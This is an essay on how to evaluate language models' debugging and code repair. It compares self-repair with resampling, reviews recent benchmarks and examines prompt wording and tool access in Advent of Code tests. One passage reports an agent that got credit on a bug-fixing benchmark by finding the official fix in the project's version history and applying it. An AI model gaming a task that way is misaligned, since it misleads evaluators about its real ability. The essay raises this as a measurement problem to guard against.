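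In self-correction without feedback, the tester asks a model to review its answer without giving it test results or saying whether the answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that this can make answers to reasoning problems less accurate, according to the summary in *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026). Results for code are more mixed. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2024, first released in 2023), Chen, Lin and colleagues tested models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. GPT-4 solved 72.8% at first and 76.4% after writing out what its programs would do, without running them. With real test results it reached 80.6%. Codex, an older model, fell from 61.4% to 57.6% when it had to judge its own programs without running or explaining them.

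A model can sometimes debug by inspecting its code, but outside feedback makes it much more reliable at recognizing that a program is wrong. A model that cannot tell which of its programs are wrong may also break some that were right.

### Behaviour and outcome

A tester can judge debugging by behaviour, asking whether the model printed values and isolated the fault, or by outcome, asking whether the program ended up fixed. The criteria usually agree. They come apart, or give no clear answer, in cases like these:

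| Case | Behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds the fault by reasoning and prints nothing | Counts if isolating the fault is enough, fails if the tester requires prints | Fixed |
| The model rewrites the whole program and the new one passes | Unclear | Fixed |
| The model prints diagnostics and misreads them | Looks like debugging | Not fixed |
| A reasoning model corrects the bug before it shows any code | Hidden | No visible failure to fix |

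The first case, SnapDragon's day 3, seems to count as debugging because the model named its two errors and then fixed them. Printing shows what values a program produces, so a model that can work them out unaided needs it less. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* that earlier language models correctly predicted the output of short Python functions 46–81% of the time, while recent reasoning models do so 93–98% of the time. A criterion that requires print statements will therefore miss more and more real debugging.

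A full rewrite that passes is weak evidence of debugging, because a program written from scratch might have passed too. The tester can look for signs that the model used the failed version, for instance by planting a different bug and seeing whether the correction changes, as the previous section described. A full rewrite is enough for anyone who only wants the star, but it is much less welcome in a large shared codebase, where somebody has to review every changed line.

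SnapDragon's day 10 is the third case, a real debugging attempt that failed at the second step. Judging by outcome alone would group it with a run where the model never looked for the fault, although the two failures need different remedies.

The last case causes the most trouble with current models. Suppose a reasoning model writes `>=` in its working, tries 60, 40 and 80, gets the wrong answer, 3, and corrects the sign before submitting its program. The tester sees a correct first attempt and no debugging. The model's measured repair rate may also fall, because the only programs left to repair are those with bugs that its own checks missed. The obvious remedy is to give the model a broken program that it did not write.

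Judging debugging by whether the program gets fixed can also give credit for copying. In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) gave agents real software bugs to fix. In an early run, one agent searched the project's version history, found the official fix and applied it. The researchers removed the history from later runs.

Scoring by outcome still seems the better default, because it can be automated and does not penalise unfamiliar methods. But a fixed program is evidence of debugging only if the tester can also show that the model did not just get lucky on another try.

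### Repair against resampling at equal budget

Any second attempt gives a model another chance to succeed, even without feedback. A fair test of repair therefore compares it with writing a new program from scratch using the same amount of compute.

Suppose a fresh program solves a puzzle with chance 0.3. Two independent fresh programs both fail with chance 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so at least one succeeds with chance 0.51. If the tester instead uses the second attempt to repair a failed first program, and repair succeeds with chance *r*, the total chance is 0.3 + 0.7*r*, which exceeds 0.51 only if *r* is above 0.3. In general, repair improves on a second fresh program only if it succeeds more often than a fresh program does.

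If the model repairs 20% of its failures, its score rises from 30% to 44%, which is less than the 51% it would have reached by resampling. A tester who doesn't make this comparison may conclude that feedback helped.

The threshold of 0.3 assumes that all puzzles are equally hard, but Advent of Code puzzles vary in difficulty. If a fresh program has a 0.6 chance of solving each of 50 puzzles and no chance of solving another 50, the average is still 0.3. After one attempt at each puzzle, the model would have solved 30 and failed 70, of which only 20 are solvable. A second fresh program for each failed puzzle would solve 12 of the 70, or about 17%. Repair then has to beat only 17%, because the first round has already removed many of the solvable puzzles.

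If *p̄* is the average chance of success across the puzzles and Var(*p*) is its variance, repair wins when its success rate *r* on the failed puzzles satisfies

$$r > \bar{p} - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{1-\bar{p}}$$

In the example, this is 0.3 − 0.09/0.7, or 0.17 again. The more the puzzles differ in difficulty, the lower the threshold.

When tasks vary in difficulty, a second attempt at the failed ones can succeed much less often than the first-attempt score suggests. One of the agents that Magnuson and colleagues tested solved 56.7% of its tasks in a single run, and at least one of two runs succeeded on 64.7%. The second run therefore solved only about 18% of the tasks that the first had failed. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved 57% of them. A tester who wants to know whether repair is worthwhile should measure the resampling rate on the same puzzles instead of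 inferring it from the first-attempt score.

"Equal budget" also needs a unit. Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, covers more than counting programs because it includes the explanations a model writes before a repair and the failed code and error messages it has to read.

### Experiments with self-repair

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made this comparison early on in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* A model wrote several programs, a harness ran them on tests, and the model then explained and corrected the ones that failed. The researchers compared this with resampling, which means generating the same number of fresh programs. Starting with a varied set of programs helped more than repeatedly repairing a bad one. On 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems of varying difficulty, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as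 resampling when it wrote ten initial programs and repaired each once. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it did 0.97 times as well. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally on these tasks, and only with many initial programs.

Another of their experiments separated locating the fault from changing the code. Sixteen people wrote explanations of what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 then wrote repairs based on these explanations and on its own. The repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human ones. GPT-4 could often correct a fault once somebody had found it but was much less reliable at finding it, which describes its weakness more precisely than "non-existent" debugging skills.

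The self-debugging results of Chen and colleagues are more favorable to repair, but debugging and resampling had unequal budgets. When GPT-4's first program for an MBPP problem failed, generating one new program raised its overall score from 72.8% to 77.0%, while debugging with test results raised it to 80.6%. Debugging could take up to ten turns, although successful cases mostly needed no more than three. Resampling had the advantage of using all three of the problem's tests to decide when to retry, while the debugging model was shown only one. The 3.6-point gain over resampling therefore can't be attributed to feedback alone.

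Self-repair then became a standard benchmark task. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 612 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and August 2024. In the self-repair task, a model writes a program and, if it fails, receives the error message or a failing test case and gets one chance to fix it. The score is the share of problems solved on either attempt. This is a sensible measure of how useful a model is with feedback but a poor measure of repair, because a model that solves 60% at first and repairs nothing scores the same as one that solves 40% and repairs a third of its failures. Jain and colleagues found that closed models led open ones by more on self-repair than on plain code generation, which suggests that repair does contribute to the differences between models.

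*ELABORATION* (2025) also judges debugging by the final code. Yang, Liu and colleagues had a model play an expert programmer who gives advice, and the average score of four large models on unseen contest problems rose from 37.0% to 47.1%. The simulated expert could draw on correct solutions and helped with understanding and planning as well as debugging, so debugging can account for only part of this gain.

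Two studies from 2026 suggest that the value of repair depends on the strength of the model. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to five attempts at each problem, with error messages after every failure. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. For four of them, Arimbur also tried five fresh programs per problem:

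| Model | After repair | After resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The smallest model did better with fresh programs (resampling), and the others did as well or better with repair. These differences are only suggestive, because each amounts to a handful of problems and only the resampling runs used randomness. Repair also used fewer tokens, partly because it stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas resampling apparently always produced all five programs.

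Arimbur's breakdown by type of error is more relevant to Advent of Code. The models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran normally and gave a wrong result. An undefined name produces an error message that identifies it, but when a program only outputs a wrong number, as the faulty sledge program does, the model has to find the bug itself.

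Verma's experiment adds a control that the others lack. Some retries included the failed program with real test output, some included it with only a notice that it was wrong, and others started afresh. With up to eight retries, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 74.9% by starting afresh and 68.8% in both of the other conditions. Seeing its own failed program lowered its score, and the test output made no measurable difference. A comparison with no retries at all would have made the same feedback appear to add 12.2 points.

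At 7 billion parameters, the disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. Verma found that it was smaller for models with better first attempts, which makes sense if a model tends to stay close to the program it has just seen. Verma's models are all far smaller than the leading ones, so the result is a warning about small models and missing controls. It gives no reason to think that current large models should ignore their errors.

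### Tests that start from a broken program

If the tester supplies the bug, a reasoning model can't remove it before the test begins, and the correct fix is known. Several recent benchmarks supply the bug.

Some researchers have studied whether models should debug with the tools that programmers use. *debug-gym*, a test environment from 2025, gave models access to pdb, Python's standard debugger, which can pause a program and display its variables. Daxerer and colleagues report that access to the debugger lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

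Magnuson and colleagues then compared the pdb debugger with an ordinary command line, keeping the rest of the setup nearly the same. They used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, solved 56.7% with the command line and 40.3% with the debugger. Nemotron-3-Ultra, another open model, solved 56.7% and 49.6%, respectively. In any pair of runs, the models seemed to solve some tasks only with the command line and others only with the debugger, but most of this was chance variation between runs. Two command-line runs combined solved more tasks than one command-line run combined with one debugger run. Using a debugger as a professional would evidently doesn't indicate that a model debugs better, at least for models that may have had little training with one.

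*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures how closely a model's changes match those needed to fix a program. The researchers planted bugs in working programs and recorded the lines that needed changing. *Recall* is the share of bugs the model fixes. *Precision* is, roughly, the share of its changed lines that were necessary. Changing only the comparison sign in the sledge program gives a precision of 1. Rewriting all seven lines with the same result gives about 1/7, though the benchmark makes a small allowance for extra edits.

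Two models with almost the same pass rate differed widely in precision, even though the prompt told both to change as little as possible. On programs with one to four single-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76.1% of the time with a precision of 39.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 75.7% of the time with a precision of 71.8%. On a smaller set with longer bugs, the newer GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% of the time with a precision of 60.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 75.8% of the time with a precision of 77.8%.

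Low precision on the benchmark usually comes from unnecessary edits rather than from regenerating the whole program. When the researchers inspected passing corrections that had changed too much, about two thirds of the edits altered code that was already correct, and only 7.8% were complete rewrites. Precision also depends on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points without the instruction to make minimal changes. An untidy correction may therefore reflect the tester's instructions more than the model's understanding of the bug.

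The most recent results come from Daxerer and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and the open model Qwen 3.8 in October 2026. They planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to LeetCode problems, which are short programming exercises, and asked the models to find the faulty line. The models found 98.2–99.9% of the faults without running any code. The researchers then disguised the programs by renaming variables, adding useless code and rewriting loops, in case the models had memorised the originals. The models still found 96.7–99.9% of the faults.

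The researchers also offered the models a debugger and a tool for running short scripts. On the undisguised programs, Luna 6 used neither in 91.2% of runs and still found about 98% of the faults. By the original Motte tester's criterion, it hardly ever debugged. On disguised programs, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 made about 60% fewer errors when instructed to gather evidence with the tools, but used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. Sol 6.1 made almost no errors even without the instruction.

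For short programs with a clear description, current models are very good at the step that was hardest for GPT-4 in 2023. The test is easier than an Advent of Code puzzle in some ways. The models were told that the program contained exactly one bug, so they did not have to notice it. They also did not have to fix it or check the fix. The unmodified programs were typically 8 to 19 lines long, depending on the difficulty of the exercise. Larger programs leave more room for failure, as the SWE-bench results show, although those results came from two open models, not the strongest systems. Researchers have also begun to build tests on harder material, such as *DDBench* (2026), which covers debugging in distributed systems, where a program runs across several machines.

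## Fixed prompts and open conversation

SnapDragon objected to the 2023 test because its fixed prompts didn't let GPT-4 play around with a puzzle the way a person can. A free-form test can give more freedom to the model, the tester, or both. The model can choose its next step, such as asking to see some output before it writes more code. The tester can choose what to say next, which includes rewording the prompt and giving hints. These two kinds of freedom have very different effects on what the score means.

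### The model's freedom and the tester's freedom

In *advent24-llm*, the programmer jerpint tested models on the 2024 puzzles. Each model got one prompt and returned one script. The tester ran the script, recorded whether it printed the right answers, and sent nothing back to the model.

In *Advent of Code 2024*, the software engineer jackpal (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1206 the same puzzles and manually ran the Python programs it wrote. When a program failed, jackpal debugged it, asked for another try or gave a hint, depending on what seemed useful.

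By contrast, the coding agent that Ronacher (2025) used on the 2025 puzzles opened the website in a browser, read each puzzle, fetched the input and worked through both parts on its own. Ronacher mostly just had to start it, sometimes for several puzzles in one session.

Both kinds of freedom are common in everyday use. *advent of code 2025 wrapup* describes a participant's own work with an agent in Antigravity, a coding tool. The participant edited and commented on the code while the agent was still running.

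| | Tester keeps to fixed rules | Tester can adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Model only writes code | jerpint's single prompt | jackpal's debugging and hints |
| Model chooses its next step | Ronacher's agent | The Antigravity user and agent |

The conversations in *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024* were closer to Ronacher's agent than to jackpal's coaching, because the tester ran the code and passed back the results, as a harness does.

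An agent harness does that job more reliably than a human tester. It returns the output of whatever command the model gives, in the same form for every model, and it cannot reveal that an answer is nearly right. It gives the model the freedom that SnapDragon wanted and leaves the tester with no decisions to make once the test has started. The tester's earlier choices, such as the tools and the stopping rule, can still limit a model's performance, but the tester makes them once and can publish them, which is hard to do with a tester's tone or patience.

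### The case for a fixed prompt

A fixed prompt makes models easier to compare. If one model gets a short request and another gets a long conversation, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from the models.

A fixed prompt also stops the tester from doing part of the work. Gemini solved 29 of the 49 parts of the 2024 event from the description alone, eight more with what jackpal calls simple assistance, and seven more with strong hints. Its score is 59%, 76% or 90%, depending on which of the assisted solutions are counted.

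Some of the hints were complete methods that Gemini only had to turn into programs. For the second part of day 16, jackpal pasted in a lightly edited Reddit comment with instructions to compute the shortest distances from the start, compute them again from the end, and look for positions where the two add up to the answer from part one. Even the simple assistance was fairly substantial. The scale jackpal used has a level for programs that needed only a nudge such as "make it run faster", but all eight parts were at the levels for mistakes that Gemini needed help to debug.

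A tester's judgment can also change whether a puzzle counts as solved. The second part of day 14 required finding when moving robots would form a picture of a Christmas tree, but didn't describe the picture. The tester on The Motte counted this as a failure for both models, reasoning that they could have proposed likely candidates and asked the tester to look at them. Another tester, jackpal, told Gemini to find the moment when the most robots stood next to each other, and counted the part as solved with a strong hint. Both decisions are defensible, but only the first measures whether a model can find an approach without a hint.

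Hints can help show where a failure lies. Gemini could not solve day 20 alone but solved it easily once it had the method, so finding the method was the obstacle. On day 21 and the second part of day 15, it failed even when jackpal spelled out what to do, so it also had trouble writing the program. In a test with one prompt and no replies, all of these failures score zero. A sensible approach is to give hints after the scored attempt and report those results separately, as jackpal more or less did.

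### The case against a fixed prompt

The main objection to a fixed prompt is that its wording may suit one model and handicap another. A fixed prompt can still show how well a model serves casual users, because they don't tailor their requests to each model, and a model that needs special wording is less useful to them. The objection holds for tests of capability, because identical wording does not guarantee equivalent conditions.

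In Scott Logic's December 2024 test, the system prompt told every model to write a JavaScript function and added, "Do not describe your approach, only return the JavaScript code." An ordinary model such as GPT-4 can reason step by step only in the text of its reply, so this instruction left it almost no room to reason. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, lost very little because it had already worked through the puzzle before it began its reply.

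Scott Logic found o1-mini far ahead of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over the first 11 days. Much of that lead is probably real, since o1-mini's training was meant to improve its reasoning. But the test cannot separate the effect of better reasoning from the effect of being allowed to reason at all. Scott Logic acknowledged that step-by-step prompting might have helped the older models, but said it was more interested in how they performed "out of the box". However, chat models usually explain their approach by default unless told not to.

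A fair compromise is to put the same effort into tuning each model's prompt on practice puzzles, then freeze the prompts before the real test. This is slightly awkward with Advent of Code because the obvious practice puzzles come from earlier years, and a model may have seen their solutions in training. A prompt that works well for recalling a solution may not be the best one for solving a new puzzle.

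Freezing the prompt matters as much as tuning it, because help can get into a prompt as easily as into a conversation. On day 23, which was about finding groups of computers that are all connected to each other, Gemini chose the right approach but wrote faulty code. jackpal then changed the system prompt to recommend networkx, a Python library for network problems, and Gemini solved both parts using a function from it. The final table accurately lists both parts as solved with no additional prompts, but by then the system prompt contained advice that jackpal had added because of this puzzle.

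### One prompt, one script

On December 26, 2024, jerpint tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with the same prompt for every puzzle. The prompt allowed the models to explain their reasoning before the code. It was the first and only version, because jerpint thought that the puzzle descriptions were already clear and that prompt engineering would have little effect.

The models did worse than jerpint expected, and much worse than jerpint had done unaided. One suggested explanation was that models are good at reusing program templates from familiar problems but not at solving new ones. The results from The Motte count against this. The puzzles there were from the same event and just as new, but in open conversation Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37 of the 49 parts (22 first parts and 15 second parts) and GPT-4o solved 30.

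The two tests differed in much more than the wording of the prompt:

| | jerpint | *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024* |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One script for both parts | Normally one part at a time |
| Puzzle input | In a file that the script had to read | Attached to the conversation for Claude |
| Feedback | None | Results of running the code |
| Marking | Against jerpint's own answers | By the puzzle website |

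The marking rule limited the models' scores because jerpint had not solved every part and could not check answers to the unsolved ones. The models lost very few stars this way, by jerpint's estimate. Seeing both parts at once may have helped them, because they could plan for the second part while writing the first. The two tests may also have used different versions of Claude, since jerpint used the October 2024 release and the forum write-up gives only the model's name.

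Feedback probably made the largest difference. Many of jerpint's scripts ran past the 300-second limit and some crashed, and the model did not get to see the failure and try again, as it would in a conversation. Jerpint thought that a person who reviewed the code, or a model that could run it, would probably have fixed some of these failures. The two results are weak evidence about the effect of fixed and free prompts, because an agent harness would have supplied the same feedback with a fixed prompt.

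### What one sentence can do

Cases where a tester changed one sentence and kept the rest give better evidence about wording. The Day 11 puzzle of 2024 was to count the stones after a long series of steps in which stones keep splitting. In the Scott Logic test, o1-mini's first program tracked every stone, which would have taken days to run. Scott Logic then added a sentence to the system prompt asking the model to consider "smart algorithmic methods and mathematical techniques". The new program stored results it had already computed and finished in less than a second.

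This seems to undercut jerpint's assumption that wording would hardly matter, at least for programs that are too slow. But Scott Logic reports no second run with the old prompt, so part of the improvement might have come from trying again.

The change also affects Scott Logic's headline result. The post reports that o1-mini solved 86% of the first 22 parts, or 19, and lists the failures as the second part of day 6 and both parts of day 9. Day 11 must therefore be among the successes. Since the original prompt had produced a program that was far too slow, this implies that the 86% includes the changed prompt, though the post does not say so. If only the second part of day 11 had timed out, the original prompt would have scored 18, or 82%. The post describes the extra sentence only for o1-mini. If the older models never received it, the comparison with them was slightly uneven.

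One part out of 22 is a small difference. It matters mainly because a change like this is natural to make, and it is easy to forget that the resulting score comes from two prompts.

Advice that helps a model with one puzzle can hurt its performance on others. When jackpal added "be sure to handle very large inputs" to Gemini's standing prompt, the instruction helped with some puzzles but caused more problems than it solved, because it led Gemini to choose less common data structures and make more mistakes with them. The same instruction worked better as a follow-up when a program was too slow. Gemini also kept splitting lists at the comma and leaving a stray space in front of each item, and jackpal never found a prompt that reliably prevented this.

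These observations come from one person's notes, without repeated runs, but they suggest that conversation has a practical advantage because the tester can give advice when it is relevant. A fixed prompt has to include the advice for every puzzle or for none. An agent that runs its own code and sees that its program is too slow gets the same cue at the right moment, without a tester deciding when to give it.

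### Story versions and neutral versions

The 2023 tester cut the Elves' story from the puzzles by hand, which may make them slightly easier for the model. Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024) tested this in *PECC*. They took 392 puzzle parts from Advent of Code and wrote a short, neutral version of each. In one original, for example, the reader goes through the graphic design department of the Easter Bunny's headquarters before reaching the question of how many of the listed triangles are possible. The neutral version begins with the list of side lengths and describes the input format.

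The results of single attempts (pass@1) went in opposite directions for the two strongest models:

| Model | Story, one attempt | Neutral, one attempt | Story, three attempts | Neutral, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.5% | 28.3% | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37.8% | 41.3% | 51.3% | 46.3% |

The models scored almost the same with the original stories, but Claude 3 Haiku led by 13 points with the neutral versions. If a tester had used only one version, their conclusion about which model was better would have depended on which version they chose. Opponents of a single fixed wording worry about this problem.

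The gap for Claude 3 Haiku is not very reliable, because it is only 14 of the 392 parts and reverses when each model gets three attempts. GPT-3.5 did better on the stories by 40 parts, and its gap grows with more attempts. Stories did not consistently help or hurt across the ten models in the study. With one attempt, four did better on the stories, five did better on the neutral versions, and one did equally well on both.

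Haller and colleagues suggest that the stories provide useful context, but memorization is at least as plausible an explanation. They confirmed that several of the models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, had seen the original puzzles in training, since these models could reproduce a puzzle from its year and day. The original text may have helped them recall a familiar solution, and the rewrite may have made that recall harder.

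The other half of the study fits this explanation. Haller and colleagues also added stories to 806 terse mathematical problems from the website Project Euler. Scores fell with the stories, from 7.2% to 5.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 5.6% to 4.6% for Claude 3 Haiku. If stories helped by giving context, we might expect them to help here too. In most of these comparisons, the models did better on the original version. A rewrite can also lose or blur a detail, which would again favour the originals.

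PECC shows that presentation can change a score by ten points or more, but it probably overstates the effect for puzzles a model has never seen. A cleaner experiment would use each day's puzzle, rewritten on the morning it appears.

### Whether strong models are still sensitive to wording

Before these tests, researchers had reported that small changes in a prompt can have large effects. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that formatting alone, such as capital letters, spacing and separators, could significantly change a model's score. In 2024 Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instructions significantly changed accuracy and could change how models ranked. This work became a standard reason to distrust any score based on one prompt.

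Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the effect came from how the answers were marked. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates and marked the answers in two ways. One was the usual automatic method, which for multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities the model gave each option instead of reading a written answer. In the other, a language model judged whether the written answer was right.

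On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under automatic marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

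None of the six test sets involved code, but one, a set of mathematics problems, is a reasonable stand-in. Its automatic marking could recognise equivalent answers written in different ways, and there the two methods gave equally stable results. Advent of Code answers are usually single numbers or short strings, which are easy to mark. In jerpint's test, a script got credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in its output, so a stray word would not have lost it credit. Programs that ran for days on the day 11 puzzle would have failed under any marking rule. Bad marking is therefore unlikely to explain much of the sensitivity seen in these puzzles.

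Average scores can also stay stable across prompts while individual answers change between right and wrong. When Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 300 questions, they gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template. Such changes largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, but they may not in an event with only 24 or 49 parts.

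*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that they were still sensitive to wording. Across six sets of multiple-choice questions, the least favourable kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points on average, but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7 points. The GPT-5 estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points, and the model was running with minimal reasoning, so this is not its best performance. Typing errors and other damage to individual words lowered both models' scores more, by up to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5.

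Letting a model reason first made it only slightly more robust to damaged wording, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.4 points with step-by-step reasoning and 2.8 points without it. Reasoning improved its accuracy on both clean and damaged questions, which is a good reason to allow it, but the choice of wording still matters.

Brittlebench's score drops for code are much larger, but they come from two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Damage to individual words reduced their HumanEval scores from 47.6% to 1.8% and from 37.2% to 0.9%, respectively. HumanEval gives a model the beginning of a program to complete, and Romanou and colleagues found that the models copied the broken words into their code. A variable called "number" might acquire a space in the middle, for example, and the program would no longer run. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) makes the general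 point that a change in pass@k cannot show where a failure began. An Advent of Code tester who copies the puzzle text from the website is unlikely to encounter this particular failure.

The scores on undamaged prompts are more surprising. In Arimbur's repair experiment, the same two models finished at 93.3% and 92.7% on the same 164 problems. No model in that experiment gained more than 17.1 points from repair, so these two models' first attempts must have succeeded at least 75% of the time. Brittlebench's standard setup produced scores more than 25 points lower, even with undamaged prompts. The choice of setup apparently lowered these models' scores more than most of the deliberate changes did. For instance, adding extra blank space or quotation marks around the problem lowered Llama's score by 10.8 points and Qwen's by 6.5.

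*From Failing to Passing* (Akli, Akli and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on a fairly recent commercial model and harder programming problems. It tests whether rewording can raise a score instead of lowering it. An automated search produced rules for rewriting problem texts and kept a new set of rules only if a coding model solved more problems with it. A typical rule turns "1 ≤ n ≤ 10⁵" into "n is at least 1 and at most 100000". The rules could clarify information but not add any.

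The rules came from a search with an open model, Codestral 22B, but they also worked for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had failed 72 of 300 LiveCodeBench problems. It solved 26 of those after rewording and repaired 20 when it instead saw its failed program and the error. On 300 interview-style problems from APPS, rewording fixed 30 of 108 failures and repair fixed 22.

Like SnapDragon, Akli and colleagues retried only failures and did not compare the new wording with simply asking again, so some of the 26 successes might have happened without the rules. Another kind of rewriting, based on the error message, provides a partial check because it also gave the model another attempt with new wording. It fixed 21 of the 72 LiveCodeBench failures but only 15 of the 108 APPS failures, half as many as the rules did. At least on APPS, the particular wording seems to have mattered, not just the extra attempt.

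Advent of Code puzzles are already written in plain English, so rules for translating mathematical notation would rarely be useful. A better prompt could also hardly raise the scores of the strongest coding agents. Ronacher's agent solved every puzzle in 2025 with little more than an instruction to proceed, so on similar puzzles different wording could only lower its score or leave it unchanged.

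## Running code and seeing the real input

Ronacher's agent could run its own programs and open the real puzzle input, while GPT-4 in the 2023 API test could do neither. Testers often grant or withhold both kinds of access, but each helps with different problems, and some tests offer only one.

### Four levels of access to execution

A model can edit code using only its text, but it needs information about what the program does to detect a bug, locate it or check a fix. Testers differ in how they let the model get this information.

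A model that can't run code has to work out what the program does by reading it. This is easy enough for the sledge program with three parcels, but a real puzzle program may run through thousands of steps, and a model that makes a mistake while tracing them gets no sign of it.

When a person runs the code, the model learns only what the person reports. The model can notice the sledge bug from the verdict "wrong", but it can't locate the bug. To find it, the model can ask for a run that prints `load` at every parcel, but each such run takes another exchange, and the person and the model have to agree on who does what. SnapDragon mentions in *ChatGPT does Advent of Code 2023* that there was confusion on day 3 over which of the two should run the code.

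A code interpreter lets the model take all four steps alone, from running the example to trying four parcels of 50. But running a program does not show whether its answer is right. If the puzzle's example had been 60, 30 and 80, the faulty program would have printed the correct answer, 2, and the model would have had no reason to check further. On the real input, the program would then print a plausible but wrong number, and only the website could reject it.

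In a full environment, the model also has files, a command line and sometimes a web browser. It can save its tests, time its program, install libraries (which may use up part of a time limit) and submit answers if the tester allows it. If an answer is rejected, it can search the real input for places where the load reaches exactly 100. But Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that new problems offer no protection if a model can look for solutions online during the test.

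| Access | Notice | Locate | Change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No execution | By tracing the code in text | By tracing | Yes | By tracing |
| A person runs the code | If the person reports the output or a verdict | If the report is detailed enough | Yes | With another exchange |
| Code interpreter | On the example and the model's own cases | By printing values | Yes | On the same cases |
| Full environment | Also on the real input, if the model can submit answers | Also in the real input | Yes | Also against the website |

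### What the puzzle input adds

A program always receives the puzzle input when it runs. The tester decides separately whether the model sees that input. A tester can paste the input into a chat with no interpreter, or let an agent run code on the examples while withholding the real input.

For most puzzles, the description and example are enough to write a correct program. Seeing the real input mainly helps with format details and with judging how fast the program has to be. For a few puzzles, no practical program solves every input that fits the description, so the solver has to find out what is special about the real input.

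Two of the 2024 puzzles were like this. The input on day 17 was a short program for an imaginary computer. jackpal, who solved the puzzles with Gemini 1206 that December, explains that part two required reverse-engineering that particular program and writing a search to fit it. Day 24 gave a circuit of logic gates for adding two numbers, with some of the outputs swapped. jackpal relied on the fact that each swap stayed within one small unit of the circuit, which the puzzle never mentioned.

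Gemini solved neither of these second parts, but it helped somewhat when jackpal gave it specific jobs. It translated the day 17 program into Python with only one mistake and quickly wrote a search function on request. In *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024*, a model apparently got further with the day 17 program by reading it. The model worked out that the program repeatedly divides a number by 8 and outputs a digit each time. The tester had not been so impressed by a language model since ChatGPT 3.5, but did not know whether the model would have finished without a limit on the length of its reply. Claude did something similar on the second part of day 24.

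Day 12 of 2025 shows how an agent can use the input to simplify a solution. The puzzle asks which regions have room for a given set of irregular shapes, a packing problem with no known fast general method. Claude first wrote a full search. When Ronacher later asked for all the solutions together to run in under a second, Claude looked at the input and noticed that the shapes fitted in every region with enough area, so a single comparison of areas could replace the search.

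The new program gives wrong answers when there is enough area for the shapes but they still don't fit together. Such shortcuts are acceptable in Advent of Code, and people use them too. But when a model has seen the input, a star shows only that it solved the puzzle for that input, and its program may fail on another person's.

These regularities also matter to testers who replace the real inputs because Wastl asks people not to republish them. Claude wrote generators for Ronacher that produce new inputs for each day, and tried to match the difficulty of the originals. A generator that leaves out an undocumented regularity can make a manageable puzzle nearly impossible.

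### jackpal's tests of Gemini in early 2025

After the 2024 event, jackpal replaced the manual procedure with two larger tests on the same puzzles. In *Using a Gemini Thinking Model to Solve Advent of Code 2024 Puzzles*, jackpal gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking up to five conversation turns to produce a correct program. The test covered 24 programming languages, from Python and C to Smalltalk and Zig, and the share of puzzles solved ranged from 69% in the best language to 8% in the worst.

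jackpal also switched on Gemini's code interpreter, which runs Python, and the score fell:

| What Gemini could run | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Its program on the examples | 59% |
| Its program on the examples and the real input | 16% |

This is the opposite of what the four levels would lead us to expect. Real inputs can be very long, so they may have crowded out the puzzle or led the model to copy data incorrectly. The interpreter may have had a short time limit. The model was an experimental release, so it may also have had little training in combining long reasoning with tool use. A tester who had tried only the last version would have badly underestimated Gemini. Giving a model a tool is not enough to elicit what it can do with that tool.

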